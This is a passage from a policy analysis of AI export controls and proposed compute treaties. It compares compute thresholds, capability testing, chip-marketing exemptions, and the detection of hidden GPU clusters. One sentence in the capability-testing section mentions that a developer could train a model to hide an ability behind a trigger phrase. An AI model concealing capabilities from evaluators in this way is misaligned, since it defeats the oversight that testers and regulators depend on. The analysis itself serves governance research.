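The main argument for a letter is speed, because officials who learn that a product may help attackers cannot wait months for a rule. If they are worried about how one model behaves under one technique, they may also have no technical parameter to publish in a rule. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce regularly sends such letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and often follows them with public rules. Those letters concern particular buyers or destinations, whereas this one covered every foreigner.

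Anthropic said that the letter did not explain the security concern in detail, so a rival with an equally capable model could not tell whether it would receive a similar letter. The signatories of an open letter described in *Lessons Being Learned with Fable* claimed that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi 2.7, had similar capabilities. If they were right, attackers could have used another model, while CEPA, a Washington research institute, says that the ban hurt people defending computer systems. This is the foreign availability argument again, but it covers only the capabilities that the signatories knew about, and the government may have had evidence of others.

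The lack of criteria also made the government's motive hard to judge. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict similar models from other companies. Ten days before the letter, the White House had chosen a voluntary system for reviewing new models. The Transformer opinion article *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* objects that officials then used the "least answerable instrument" available.

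Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that two days earlier the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory outside testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The company objected that officials had acted without a process set out in law. A short emergency order is easier to defend if the government must then publish its reasons or withdraw the order, but the June letter did not require Commerce to do either.

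### Does capability follow training compute?

Entry 4E091 uses training compute to determine which model weights are controlled. Heim and Koessler defended this measure in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), arguing that compute correlates with capability and risk, and that officials can measure it before a model is finished. A high threshold also spares small developers, who cannot afford to reach it. But they recommended compute as a first filter, to decide which models deserve closer examination. BIS instead used it to decide most licence applications, through the presumption of denial.

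Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that much smaller models, including Meta's Llama 3 8B, outperformed within a year. A small model can still use a lot of compute if it is trained on enough data, but Llama 3 8B used only about a fifth as much as Falcon 180B by the 6ND formula. Hooker suggested adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk.

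Later evidence mostly supports Hooker. DeepSeek made its R1 model by applying reinforcement learning to its earlier V3. By the company's figures, this took 147,000 chip-hours, about 5 per cent of what V3 had needed. The score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 39 per cent for V3 to 80 per cent for R1, but an official comparing the two models' total training compute would have seen almost no difference.

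DeepSeek then distilled R1 into smaller models. It fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family on about 800,000 examples, and the result scored 73 per cent in the same competition. Alibaba had trained the original on up to 18 trillion tokens, or about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, and the fine-tuning probably added less than a thousandth of that. The distillation clause in 4E091 applied only when such data accounted for more than a tenth of the operations, so it would not have covered this method even if R1 had been a closed model above the threshold.

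The count excludes compute used after training. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 76 per cent on a set of visual puzzles, and 88 per cent when it used 172 times as much compute to answer them. Developers also do not always use more training compute to build a better model. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5.

A compute threshold may still identify the first model to reach a new level, because somebody has to pay for a large training run before others can build on it cheaply. R1 needed V3, and the distilled models needed R1. The threshold would therefore be useful to a safety regulator that watches the leading developers. It would be less useful for export control, which aims to hold back the followers, who gain most from cheap methods.

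### Finding the number from outside

An inspector who has a model's weights can count them to get the number of parameters, N. The weights file does not show the amount of training data, D, or whether the developer made the model by distillation, so the developer's own records are the main evidence for both.

Officials can also roughly estimate training compute from the hardware. Suppose a company ran 30,000 H100s for 100 days. At full speed, the chips would perform 2.56 × 10^26 operations. At the range of efficiency that Meta reported for Llama 3.1, the total would be between 9.7 × 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^26, so the company may or may not have crossed the threshold. Officials would also need to know that the chips spent all 100 days training a single model, with no time used for experiments or serving customers.

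Cloud providers can supply some of this information. BIS's 2025 guidance told providers training a large model for certain foreign customers to ask whether the customer intended to export it. But a provider sees only its own share of the work, and a developer may train on its own chips instead. The uncertainty does not matter for a model far above the threshold, but for one close to it, officials would have to either audit the company or trust it.

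### Listing by what a model can do

An entry could instead control weights according to how the model performs on a test. For example, it could cover the weights of any model that can find and exploit a given share of unfamiliar software flaws with its safeguards removed and a fixed amount of compute. This would address the danger directly and include a distilled model trained with too little compute to have been covered by 4E091.

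| Basis for listing | When officials can apply it | What they need | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training begins | The developer's records | Abilities that cost little to add |
| Name | When they know of the product | The name | Equivalents and successors |
| Measured capability | After training | The model and an agreed test | Abilities that the testers fail to bring out |

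Such a definition must specify how much computation the tester may use, because the same weights can pass or fail depending on the amount, as the o3 result shows. It must also specify the tools, since a model that can run programs and see the results will usually do better than one that can only write text. If officials publish the questions, developers can train on them, but if they keep the questions secret, an exporter cannot classify its own product. A developer could also train a model to hide an ability unless the user enters a particular phrase.

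Official testing is still feasible. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, successor to the AI Safety Institute, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. An official evaluation of Kimi K3, a later open-weight model from Moonshot, followed in July 2026. Once weights are public, evaluators can run them on their own machines, remove the safeguards and repeat the tests without asking the developer. For closed models like Mythos, they need the company's cooperation or a legal power to demand access.

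Kimi K3 also shows the limits of such a list. Officials can test an open model most thoroughly after its release, when anybody may already have a copy. A finding that it was dangerous could not undo the release, and an American licence requirement would do little to stop a Chinese developer from publishing. Under the logic of 4E091, a strong test result would instead have been a reason to stop controlling closed models of similar ability.

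Capability tests therefore fit best as a second step. Regulators could use compute or spending to identify the few developers whose next model needs testing, as Heim and Koessler proposed, and then use the test results to decide whether its weights need a licence. The law would have to require testing before the developer publishes the weights or sends them abroad.

### Stopping the copies

However officials define model weights, licensing works only if the weights stay with licence holders. A trillion 8-bit weights take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and takes about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second link. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers. About a week later someone posted them on a public message board, and Meta could not get them back.

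Since thieves do not apply for licences, the entry would in practice have affected lawful holders, who had to choose safe countries and meet the storage conditions. Those conditions might have prevented some thefts, but they applied mainly to copies kept abroad under the exception, and a thief could equally attack a developer's servers in California.

The exclusion for published weights would have let a developer avoid the control by releasing its model's weights publicly. A company with a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have needed a licence to send the weights to one customer in Brazil, and officials would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial. The company could have posted the same weights on the internet without a licence. The exclusion follows from the general rule that the regulations do not cover published information, and BIS knew of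 no open model that large.

### The encryption precedent

Governments have put copyable items on control lists before. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition and readily allowed exports only of weak versions, typically with 40-bit secret keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number an attacker may have to try. Because of the export limits, the web browser company Netscape made a strong edition for Americans and a 40-bit edition for everyone else.

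Key length was a better parameter than training compute because anyone with the program could check it, and it exactly determined the work needed to break the code by trying every key. Limits based on key length still went out of date. In 1995 a French student broke one of Netscape's 40-bit keys in about eight days using idle time on ordinary computers. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours, although there are 65,536 times as many possible 56-bit keys as 40-bit keys.

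Copying also weakened the export controls on encryption. Phil Zimmermann wrote an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and brought no charges. Supporters later printed the source code as books, which the export rules did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into computers. Meanwhile, foreign companies sold their own strong encryption. The government moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list in 1996, and in January 2000 it allowed exports of most retail products at any key length after a review.

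The encryption entry remains in the 2025 text of the list, where BIS still set the threshold for the most common type of encryption at 56 bits, far below what every phone now uses. Exemptions for mass-market products, bank cards and many other goods make this workable. BIS also stated that it controls encryption software for what it does, not for any information it contains, and so treats it like a physical product. But in 4E091, BIS classified model weights as technology, which in export law is a form of information.

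Weights may be easier to control than encryption in one respect. A competent programmer could write strong encryption from a published description, but nobody can produce a leading model's weights from a description alone. Running many copies of a model also takes chips, which governments can count. A control on weights could therefore delay others for longer, provided that no one leaked or published equivalent weights.

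The weakened products also caused harm long after the policy ended. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the short export-grade keys of the 1990s, and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them. The attack, called FREAK, worked against Americans as well as foreigners.

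## Tiers of chips and compute in proposed AI treaties

US export rules restrict what other countries can get, but an American company may train a model of any size at home. Several groups of researchers have drafted treaties that would bind everyone. Most sort computing into tiers, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals. They would allow small training runs without restriction, require a report or a licence for larger ones, and prohibit the largest.

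A treaty can define these tiers by training compute, by a cluster's computing speed, or by both. Inspectors can count hardware before anyone uses it, but they can seldom measure training compute from outside. A cluster under a speed limit can still reach any amount of training compute if it runs for long enough, so drafts with both limits rely on the speed limit to slow down cheating on the compute limit.

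### Four proposals compared

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit. It contains a full treaty text for a coalition led by the United States and China. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes caps on both training and running AI models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of chip controls that governments could use to halt large training runs. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025) proposes routing all frontier development through a single international body.

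*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the thresholds in these proposals. The table gives its figures, with speeds converted to the equivalent number of H100s doing 16-bit arithmetic.

| Proposal | Licence, report or monitoring above | Prohibition above |
|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No figure | 10^25 FLOP |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP; 16 H100s | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 FLOP for further training of an existing model |
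| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP; 10^17 FLOP per second (about 100 H100s) | 10^27 FLOP; 10^19 FLOP per second (about 10,000) |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP; 10^18 FLOP per second (about 1,000) | 10^27 FLOP; 10^20 FLOP per second (about 100,000) |

The table's first row does not match the original paper. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 FLOP only as an example of the thresholds that trigger closer scrutiny in other regulatory proposals, and they leave the actual limit to a future governing body. Koopmanschap is an author of both papers, so the table may record what the group had in mind, but the original paper does not support citing 10^25 as their proposed ban.

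The rows for Scher and colleagues and for Aguirre match, although Aguirre's prohibition on speed applies to how fast a finished model runs, not to the size of a cluster. Under his proposal, developers would report any model that runs faster than a threshold of 10^18, and any tightly connected cluster capable of that speed would need regular permission from a remote "governor", by default the company that sold the chips.

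Aguirre's speed limits also don't specify a bit length. He equates 10^18 FLOP per second with about 1,000 H100s or 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s. The H100 figure is right for 16-bit arithmetic, but 100 B200s reach that speed only in 4-bit arithmetic, and at 16 bits it would take more than 400. Scher and colleagues deal with this by counting the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher, so a developer can't lower its total by using shorter numbers.

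Dividing a limit on total computation by the matching speed limit gives the time a cluster running at that speed would need to reach the total. This is 10^7 seconds, or 116 days, in both of Aguirre's tiers, and ten times as long, a little over three years, under the limits from Miotti and colleagues. Inspectors would therefore have much more time under the latter to notice a cluster working towards a forbidden total.

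### Monitoring from 10^22 FLOP, prohibition from 10^24

Scher and colleagues want to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test a model for that ability, so their proposed treaty relies on numerical limits. If anyone trains a model in breach of those limits without authorisation, the other governments must assume that they were trying to build superintelligence.

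| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approved techniques only, and written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

In the monitored tier, the developer must show officials all of its code and data and estimate how much compute the training will use. The American and Chinese inspectors can each refuse approval or demand changes. During training, the treaty's technical body may ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if the model's abilities look worrying. The body can grant exceptions, for example for self-driving cars or medical technology, and exempted training runs may exceed 10^24 FLOP.

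The separate limit on further training deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP each and published the weights of many. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using these models but think governments can stop large modifications.

Under this limit, the treaty would have prohibited the training that turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1, provided that officials counted generating practice answers as training. That step took 147,000 chip-hours, or between 1 and 2 × 10^23 FLOP if the chips ran at 20 to 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak. DeepSeek then used fine-tuning to pass R1's skills to a 32-billion-weight model, which probably took less than 4 × 10^21 FLOP and would fall in the free tier. Aguirre's counting rules would cover this case, because he adds the larger model's compute to that of any model distilled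 from it.

### A list of what developers may do

Above 10^22 FLOP, developers could use only methods on an "AI Technique Whitelist". The whitelist would cover model designs, training algorithms, and ways of preparing data and dividing work among chips, but not methods that leave the weights unchanged, such as better prompts. The technical body would maintain the whitelist, subject to a veto by the United States or China.

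This reverses the usual control list. Exporters may ship anything that is not listed, but developers in the monitored tier could use only listed methods. A new method would be covered as soon as it was invented, without officials having to foresee it, just as a new poison is under the chemical treaty's general ban. Inspectors would also treat an unlisted method in a developer's code as evidence of forbidden research. However, even a harmless improvement, such as a more efficient way to split text into tokens, would have to wait for approval. No such list exists yet, and it would have to be detailed enough for an inspector to compare with real code.

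### What 16 H100s can do

The speed limit applies to a "covered chip cluster", which is any set of AI chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s (an aggregate TPP above 253,184 or more than 1,280 gigabytes). BIS's TPP threshold of November 2026 is about 47 times as high. Chips belong to the same set if they are in one place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they share work over a network. Two standard eight-H100 servers are exactly at the limit, so adding a third in the same building creates a covered cluster.

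Governments would have 120 days to move every covered cluster into declared facilities under continuous inspection. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely.

The memory test matters for chips like the H20, which has little processing power relative to its memory. If only processing power counted, a buyer could put 106 H20s together without forming a covered cluster, but 14 are enough to exceed the memory limit.

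Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s partly to fit the limits on training compute. An H100 can do about 1.98 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second. At half that speed, which they call realistic but optimistic, 16 H100s do 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second. The table compares this rate with 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent of peak.

| Total | 8-bit, half of peak | 16-bit, 40 per cent of peak |
|---|---|---|
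| 10^22 FLOP (monitoring begins) | 7.3 days | 18 days |
| 10^23 FLOP (limit on further training) | 73 days | 6 months |
| 10^24 FLOP (prohibition) | 2 years | 5 years |

The cluster limit therefore protects well against a forbidden new model, since few people would run hidden chips for two years to get one that was below the frontier in 2025. It gives almost no protection to the monitored tier, which an owner of 16 undeclared H100s could enter in about a week. It gives some protection to the limit on further training, though someone could take a strong published model and reach the prohibited amount in ten weeks on hardware that no inspector visits.

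Ten such owners working together could reach 10^24 FLOP in 73 days if the distance between them did not reduce efficiency. Their chips would legally form one covered cluster because they share work over a network, but someone would have to discover the connection. The draft also prohibits research into training across scattered sites, although companies have already published methods for such training.

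Much of the technical description is still missing. The draft defines AI chips as those "designed primarily for AI computations", plus other hardware that people could effectively repurpose, and leaves a precise definition to an annex. Other annexes would list chipmaking machines, describe how officials monitor approved training and specify how to destroy a chip. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from others and prefer to rely on a cluster's total capacity. But 48 of Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming cards, each with a TPP of about 5,285, would exceed the limit. An annex would have to specify whether a gaming café with 50 computers using these cards must move them to a declared facility.

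The draft also has tiers for trade. Members could normally sell AI chips to one another with tracking, but sales of chipmaking machines would need approval from the coalition's council, initially the United States and China. Non-members would normally get neither. Even ordinary chips made at 28 nm or finer, which are used in a large share of the world's electronics, could go to non-members only with authorisation.

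### Why the limits differ a thousandfold

The compute thresholds for prohibition proposed by Scher and colleagues and by Aguirre differ by a factor of 1,000, as do their thresholds for oversight. The last two columns of the table show how each proposal would treat a new training run that used as much compute as each older model. The compute estimates come from *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024), a paper critical of compute limits.

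| Model | Training compute | Scher and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|
| LVM-3B, an image model | 7.6 × 10^21 FLOP | Free | Free |
| Gemma 7B | 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP | Monitored | Free |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | Free |
| GPT-4 | 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP | Prohibited | Reported |
| Gemini 1.5 | 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP | Prohibited | Reported |

The proposed limits differ partly because they serve different purposes. Scher and colleagues want to stop general AI from becoming any more capable. They argue that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous and that a limit set too high could be fatal, so they chose one below the scale used to train the most advanced models of August 2025. As precedent, they cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap ships they already had.

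Aguirre uses his cap as a last barrier against runaway superintelligence. He concedes that a compute limit is a blunt tool and, unless it is very low, will probably not prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society. To prevent such AI, he relies on strict legal liability and licences that depend on how autonomous, general and intelligent a model is. A model strong in all three would need approval before training even if it used far less than 10^27 FLOP. He chose that figure because no training run had yet used that much compute.

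Miotti had earlier proposed a limit one-thousandth of the one in *A Narrow Path*. *Taking control* (2023), which he wrote with Akash Wasil, proposed a moratorium above 10^24 FLOP on the grounds that AI might soon match humans and that the vast majority of AI development needed far less compute. By the time *A Narrow Path* was published, companies had trained dozens of models above 10^24 FLOP, so the older limit would have required them to return to smaller training runs, not just stop increasing them.

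The proposals also leave different margins for better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so at that rate a developer could match it within the limit of 10^24 FLOP after one year. After four years, 10^24 FLOP would achieve what took about 8 × 10^25 at the start. The margin is therefore small unless research also slows down, and the draft would ban much of that research. Aguirre's cap was above the frontier when he proposed it, so it has no such margin. He expects an international agency to lower the cap if algorithms improve.

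Cost gives a rough idea of how much commerce each limit would affect. At $2.50 per H100-hour, and with the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, 10^22 FLOP costs about $7,000. A university group or a small company can afford that, but would need inspectors from two governments on site to use more. Their prohibition begins at about $700,000 of compute. Aguirre's reporting requirement begins at about $7 million and his prohibition at about $700 million, which only a few companies could spend on one model.

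Reports under a 10^25 FLOP threshold would not stay rare, however. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have passed that level by the end of 2028. An agency could easily keep a register of that size. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that a limit below the frontier is the most cautious choice but may burden harmless work, while one above it lets through models whose abilities are hard to predict.

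### Where enforcement breaks first

A cautious limit is also harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that a treaty must control any computing capacity large enough to break it. Inspectors then have to stop declared facilities from breaking the rules, bring every new chip into a declared facility, and find existing chips that nobody declared. The "enforcement breaking point" of a measure is the threshold at which it stops working. The breaking point matters even for a treaty that starts with a high limit, because better algorithms will put dangerous models within reach of smaller clusters.

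Lowering the threshold weakens control of declared facilities less than it weakens other measures. Inspectors monitor each chip wherever it is, and they can cut the power to the whole building if they can't tell what the chips are doing. Their work becomes more expensive as the treaty covers more owners, but no particular threshold makes it impossible.

Control of new chips also remains fairly effective, because so few companies make the essential parts. TSMC produces nearly all advanced logic chips, three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes EUV scanners. In the worst case, governments could halt production. If simpler chips became dangerous, a secret factory would be more feasible, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to be larger and easier to find than the data centres inspectors would have to look for at the same threshold.

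Small data centres look like other buildings, so the search for hidden facilities fails first. The table combines their account of the visible signs with the time each facility would need at the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume.

| Hidden H100s | Visible signs | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 megawatts of power and cooling | 3 hours | 117 days |
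| 10,000 | 10 megawatts, and large cooling towers beside a small building | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning | 117 days | 320 years |

Satellites can find most facilities with at least about 10,000 H100s if the owners don't try to hide them. Electricity records become less useful below about the same size. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but millions of ordinary businesses each use about as much power as a facility with 100 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could escape detection if its owner tried to hide it.

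Enforcing a treaty that prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP requires finding clusters far smaller than satellites can reliably detect. A hidden group of 1,000 H100s could exceed that limit in less than two weeks. The same group would need 32 years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so inspectors could enforce a limit at that level with existing methods, but it would allow training runs a thousand times larger.

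The evidence for the figure of 10,000 is weak. It comes mainly from one researcher's image classifier, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better. Ownership records also help. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that further work would leave about a million unaccounted for. They left out consumer graphics cards, so their conclusion is optimistic if the threshold falls far enough for those cards to matter.

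Scher and colleagues agree that their threshold would be difficult to enforce. They think clusters of 10,000 chips are relatively easy to find, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. To find clusters, they would combine sales records, interviews with data-centre technicians, rewards for whistleblowers and surprise inspections. If controls on new chips work, this search has to succeed only once, when the treaty begins.

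### Objections to fixed limits

Many researchers who support compute thresholds do not want them to decide what is allowed. Heim and Koessler recommend them only as a first filter. LawAI's legal analysis, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, likewise treats a threshold as a reason for closer examination and not "an end in and of itself". This is a strong objection to an automatic prohibition but a weak one to a monitored tier, because a monitored tier uses the threshold as a filter.

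Scher and colleagues reply that they too would prefer to limit abilities, but nobody can reliably predict what abilities a model will have before training it. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for dangerous abilities miss dangers no one has thought of. They would use broad capability tests only to adjust the compute limit, lowering it when a model reaches a given score with less compute than earlier models needed. These replies justify using compute to decide when to pause and examine a model, but they justify a ban at a particular compute limit only if one already thinks that a single mistake could be irreversible.

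Better algorithms are a more serious problem for these proposals, and their proponents partly concede this. Aguirre notes that the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition has fallen 2.5-fold each year, and that if the same held for the most capable AI systems, a compute limit "would not be a useful one for very long". Scher and colleagues therefore propose to restrict research on more efficient training and on better AI chips. They say such restrictions would normally be a bad idea, but argue that without them governments would eventually have to monitor home computers. They also point out that progress can come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary compute about sevenfold. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, which would help inspectors.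 But the restrictions make the treaty far more intrusive than a rule about chips, and they would have to work for decades.

Ansari objects that existing compute rules rely on figures that developers report themselves, and that no current hardware can check those figures well enough for a treaty. The H100 has counters that record its operations, but they were designed for finding faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's built-in software. Secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to come into wide use. Software can recognise AI training from power use and network traffic with 95 per cent accuracy, but only when the operator isn't trying to disguise it. Until better technology exists, Scher and colleagues would station inspectors at every declared facility and switch off any chips whose use can't be verified.

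A limit on training also does nothing about models that are already dangerous to run. Scher and colleagues chose it because they assumed governments would act before such models existed. In August 2025 they judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence by doing research themselves. If governments wait until models can do that, officials would also have to monitor how people use them, which Scher and colleagues expect to be more invasive and perhaps impossible. Their numbers therefore suit the models of 2025, and a government adopting the draft now would first have to check whether that judgement still holds.

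## Telling controlled items from ordinary commerce

A treaty limit of 16 H100s could cover a gaming café. US export rules raise the same problem for single products, because training an AI model and rendering a video game use the same arithmetic. Lowering a limit usually increases over-capture (controlling harmless items) and reduces under-capture (missing dangerous ones), so a list can avoid both only if dangerous and harmless products score differently on the measure it uses.

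The table applies the thresholds of entry 3A090 to nine products, using their makers' published speeds. The fourth column is based only on TPP and performance density (TPP per square millimetre of die). The last column also applies the exemption for chips below 4,800 TPP that are not designed or marketed for data centres.

| Product | TPP | Density | By the numbers alone | With the marketing test |
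|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090, a gaming card | 5,285 | 8.7 | Listed | Listed |
| RTX 4090D, a gaming card for China | 4,707 | 7.7 | Listed | Exempt |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, a workstation card | About 8,000 | 10.7 | Listed | Listed |
| Apple A17 Pro, a phone processor | Under 1,000 | Irrelevant below 1,600 TPP | Not listed | Not listed |
| Drive AGX Thor, a car computer | About 4,000 | Over 4.6 | Listed | Exempt |
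| Tomahawk 5, a network switch chip | Near zero | Irrelevant | Not listed | Not listed |
| L4, a data-centre inference chip | 1,940 | 6.6 | Listed | Listed |
| B300, a frontier training chip | 56,000 | Over 30 | Listed | Listed |
| Server with eight H20s | 18,944 in total | 2.9 per chip | Not listed | Not listed |

A list based on the numbers alone would include a car computer that several Chinese carmakers use. It would leave out the H20 server, although the server's chips together have a higher TPP than an H100. It would also leave out the switch, which does almost no multiplication but is essential to a large cluster.

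The L4 is harder to judge. It draws only 72 watts and would be a poor choice for training a large model, so its listing would look like over-capture to someone worried about training but correct to someone worried about cheap inference. We have to decide which danger a list is meant to address before we can count its mistakes.

### Designed or marketed for data centres

Nvidia released the RTX 4090 in October 2022. A year later, BIS introduced a limit of 4,800 TPP, which the card exceeded. In December 2023 Nvidia released the 4090D for China, with the same die but 11 per cent fewer active cores, which put its TPP 2 per cent below the limit. Its performance density is still well above 5.92, the threshold for test a.2, so the 4090D is exempt only because Nvidia designs and sells it for games.

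Nvidia repeated this in January 2025 with the RTX 5090D. The ordinary RTX 5090 has a TPP of about 6,700. For the Chinese version, Nvidia kept the same number of cores and reduced only the speed of AI arithmetic, which lowered the TPP to 4,750. Most players would hardly notice the difference. The rule worked roughly as intended here, because Chinese customers got a full gaming card with less of the AI performance that BIS wanted to withhold.

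The test is only partly objective. An engineer can find some evidence of what a card was designed for in its cooling, connectors and links to other cards. But marketing is a company's own conduct, which an officer has to judge from brochures and sales records. The L4 needs a licence, while the RTX 4070 Ti, a faster gaming card with the same die design and a TPP of about 2,560, is exempt.

Buyers can also use a product in ways its maker did not intend. Nvidia's licence for its gaming software has prohibited most data-centre use since 2017, but in late 2023 news outlets reported that workshops in China were stripping RTX 4090s and rebuilding them with coolers that fit servers.

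A much larger case began in September 2026, when Nvidia introduced a workstation card called the RTX PRO 5500 that complies with the export rules. Reuters found that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of them at about $11,400 each, mainly for inference, according to *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026). These companies run some of the largest data centres in China, and they ordered far more cards than they could need for workstations. Nvidia can receive such orders without misdescribing the card, so an official would have to decide whether selling a workstation card in such numbers to a cloud company amounts to marketing it for data centres.

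Chinese orders had passed 10 million cards by December, according to *中, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보* (정, 2026), a South Korean news report that cites The Information. Orders are a poor measure of demand here because Nvidia had warned partners that they might get only 5 to 10 per cent of what they ordered, and buyers who expect rationing tend to order more than they need. Nvidia's plan to make 6 million cards over the next one to two years is a better guide. If each card has a TPP just under 4,800, together they would match the peak computing performance of about 1.8 million H100s.

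The cards would not work nearly as well as 1.8 million H100s. 정 reports that they have less memory than data-centre chips and handle data more slowly, and that linking many of them raises power use and running costs. But in early tests, ByteDance and other companies found that large numbers of linked cards can handle pretraining, the stage of training that needs the most computation, for small models. The under-capture is therefore larger than it ever was with the H20.

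BIS could replace the marketing test with a physical one. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Nvidia began putting high-bandwidth memory in its data-centre chips in 2016, while its desktop and workstation cards still use a cheaper and slower kind. A laboratory can tell the two apart, and a test for the faster memory would have covered the H20. But it would not cover the L4, which uses the cheaper kind, or the RTX PRO 5500 if that card does too.

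### Notification in place of a licence

A gaming card at or above 4,800 TPP loses the exemption, but its exporter may not need a full licence. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created an exception for such products, called Notified Advanced Computing. The exporter tells BIS about a planned sale to China at least 25 days in advance, and officials either let it go ahead or require a licence application. JD Supra, a legal news site, reports that BIS split the exception in two in 2024. The second version, for countries not under the arms embargo, requires no advance notice.

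Eligibility for this procedure is as objective as the list itself, since it depends on TPP, density and the marketing test, but officials decide the result. Nvidia built the 4090D even though the 4090 could in principle have gone to China under this procedure, presumably because shops cannot plan their stock around permission that may not be granted.

An exporter could abuse the exception by presenting a data-centre card as a workstation card. Officials could also abuse it by objecting to every notice for a product, which would ban it without a published rule. The main benefit is that BIS learns who is buying borderline products, which it would not learn if they were exempt.

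### An exemption for recommender systems

Section 744.24, the November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies, does not apply to "commercial recommender systems". These are the programs that choose which products an online shop displays or which videos a social network shows next. BIS says they "do not pose the same national security threat" as other uses of advanced chips.

This exemption depends on how the item is used, not on any parameter of the item itself. The same chip can rank videos in the morning and train a language model in the afternoon, and no examination of the hardware would reveal the change. By contrast, the drafters of the chemical schedules exempted the pesticide fonofos, a molecule that any chemist can identify.

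Small errors in the operator's account of how its chips are used can decide whether it needs a licence. Suppose a Chinese company rents 10,000 H100s in Malaysia and exempt work does not count towards the threshold of 12 million TPP. If exempt recommendation work uses 95 per cent of the chips, the other 500 have an aggregate TPP of 7.9 million, which is under the threshold. If it uses 90 per cent, the other 1,000 have 15.8 million, which is over. The operator would have to measure the split or trust its customer, and cloud providers usually avoid looking closely at what customers run.

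Recommenders are also becoming harder to distinguish from other AI. In 2024 Meta described a recommender with 1.5 trillion weights, built on a design related to the transformer. An engineer who saw such a system in training could easily mistake it for a language model, and a company that wanted to hide a language model could describe it as a recommender.

BIS's reason for the exemption is also questionable. The same rule lists "weaponized disinformation" among the dangers it is meant to reduce. A social network's recommender selects which messages millions of people see, so a government that wanted to spread disinformation might find it at least as useful as a chatbot. The exemption makes more sense as a way to spare ordinary commerce, since shops and social networks use enormous amounts of computing for recommendations.

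### Exempting American owners

The November rule requires a licence for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, but exempts buyers with a US headquarters or parent. An American cloud company can therefore put B300s in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian company there needs one for the same chips. This is probably because American prosecutors and courts have more power over a US parent company than over a Malaysian one.

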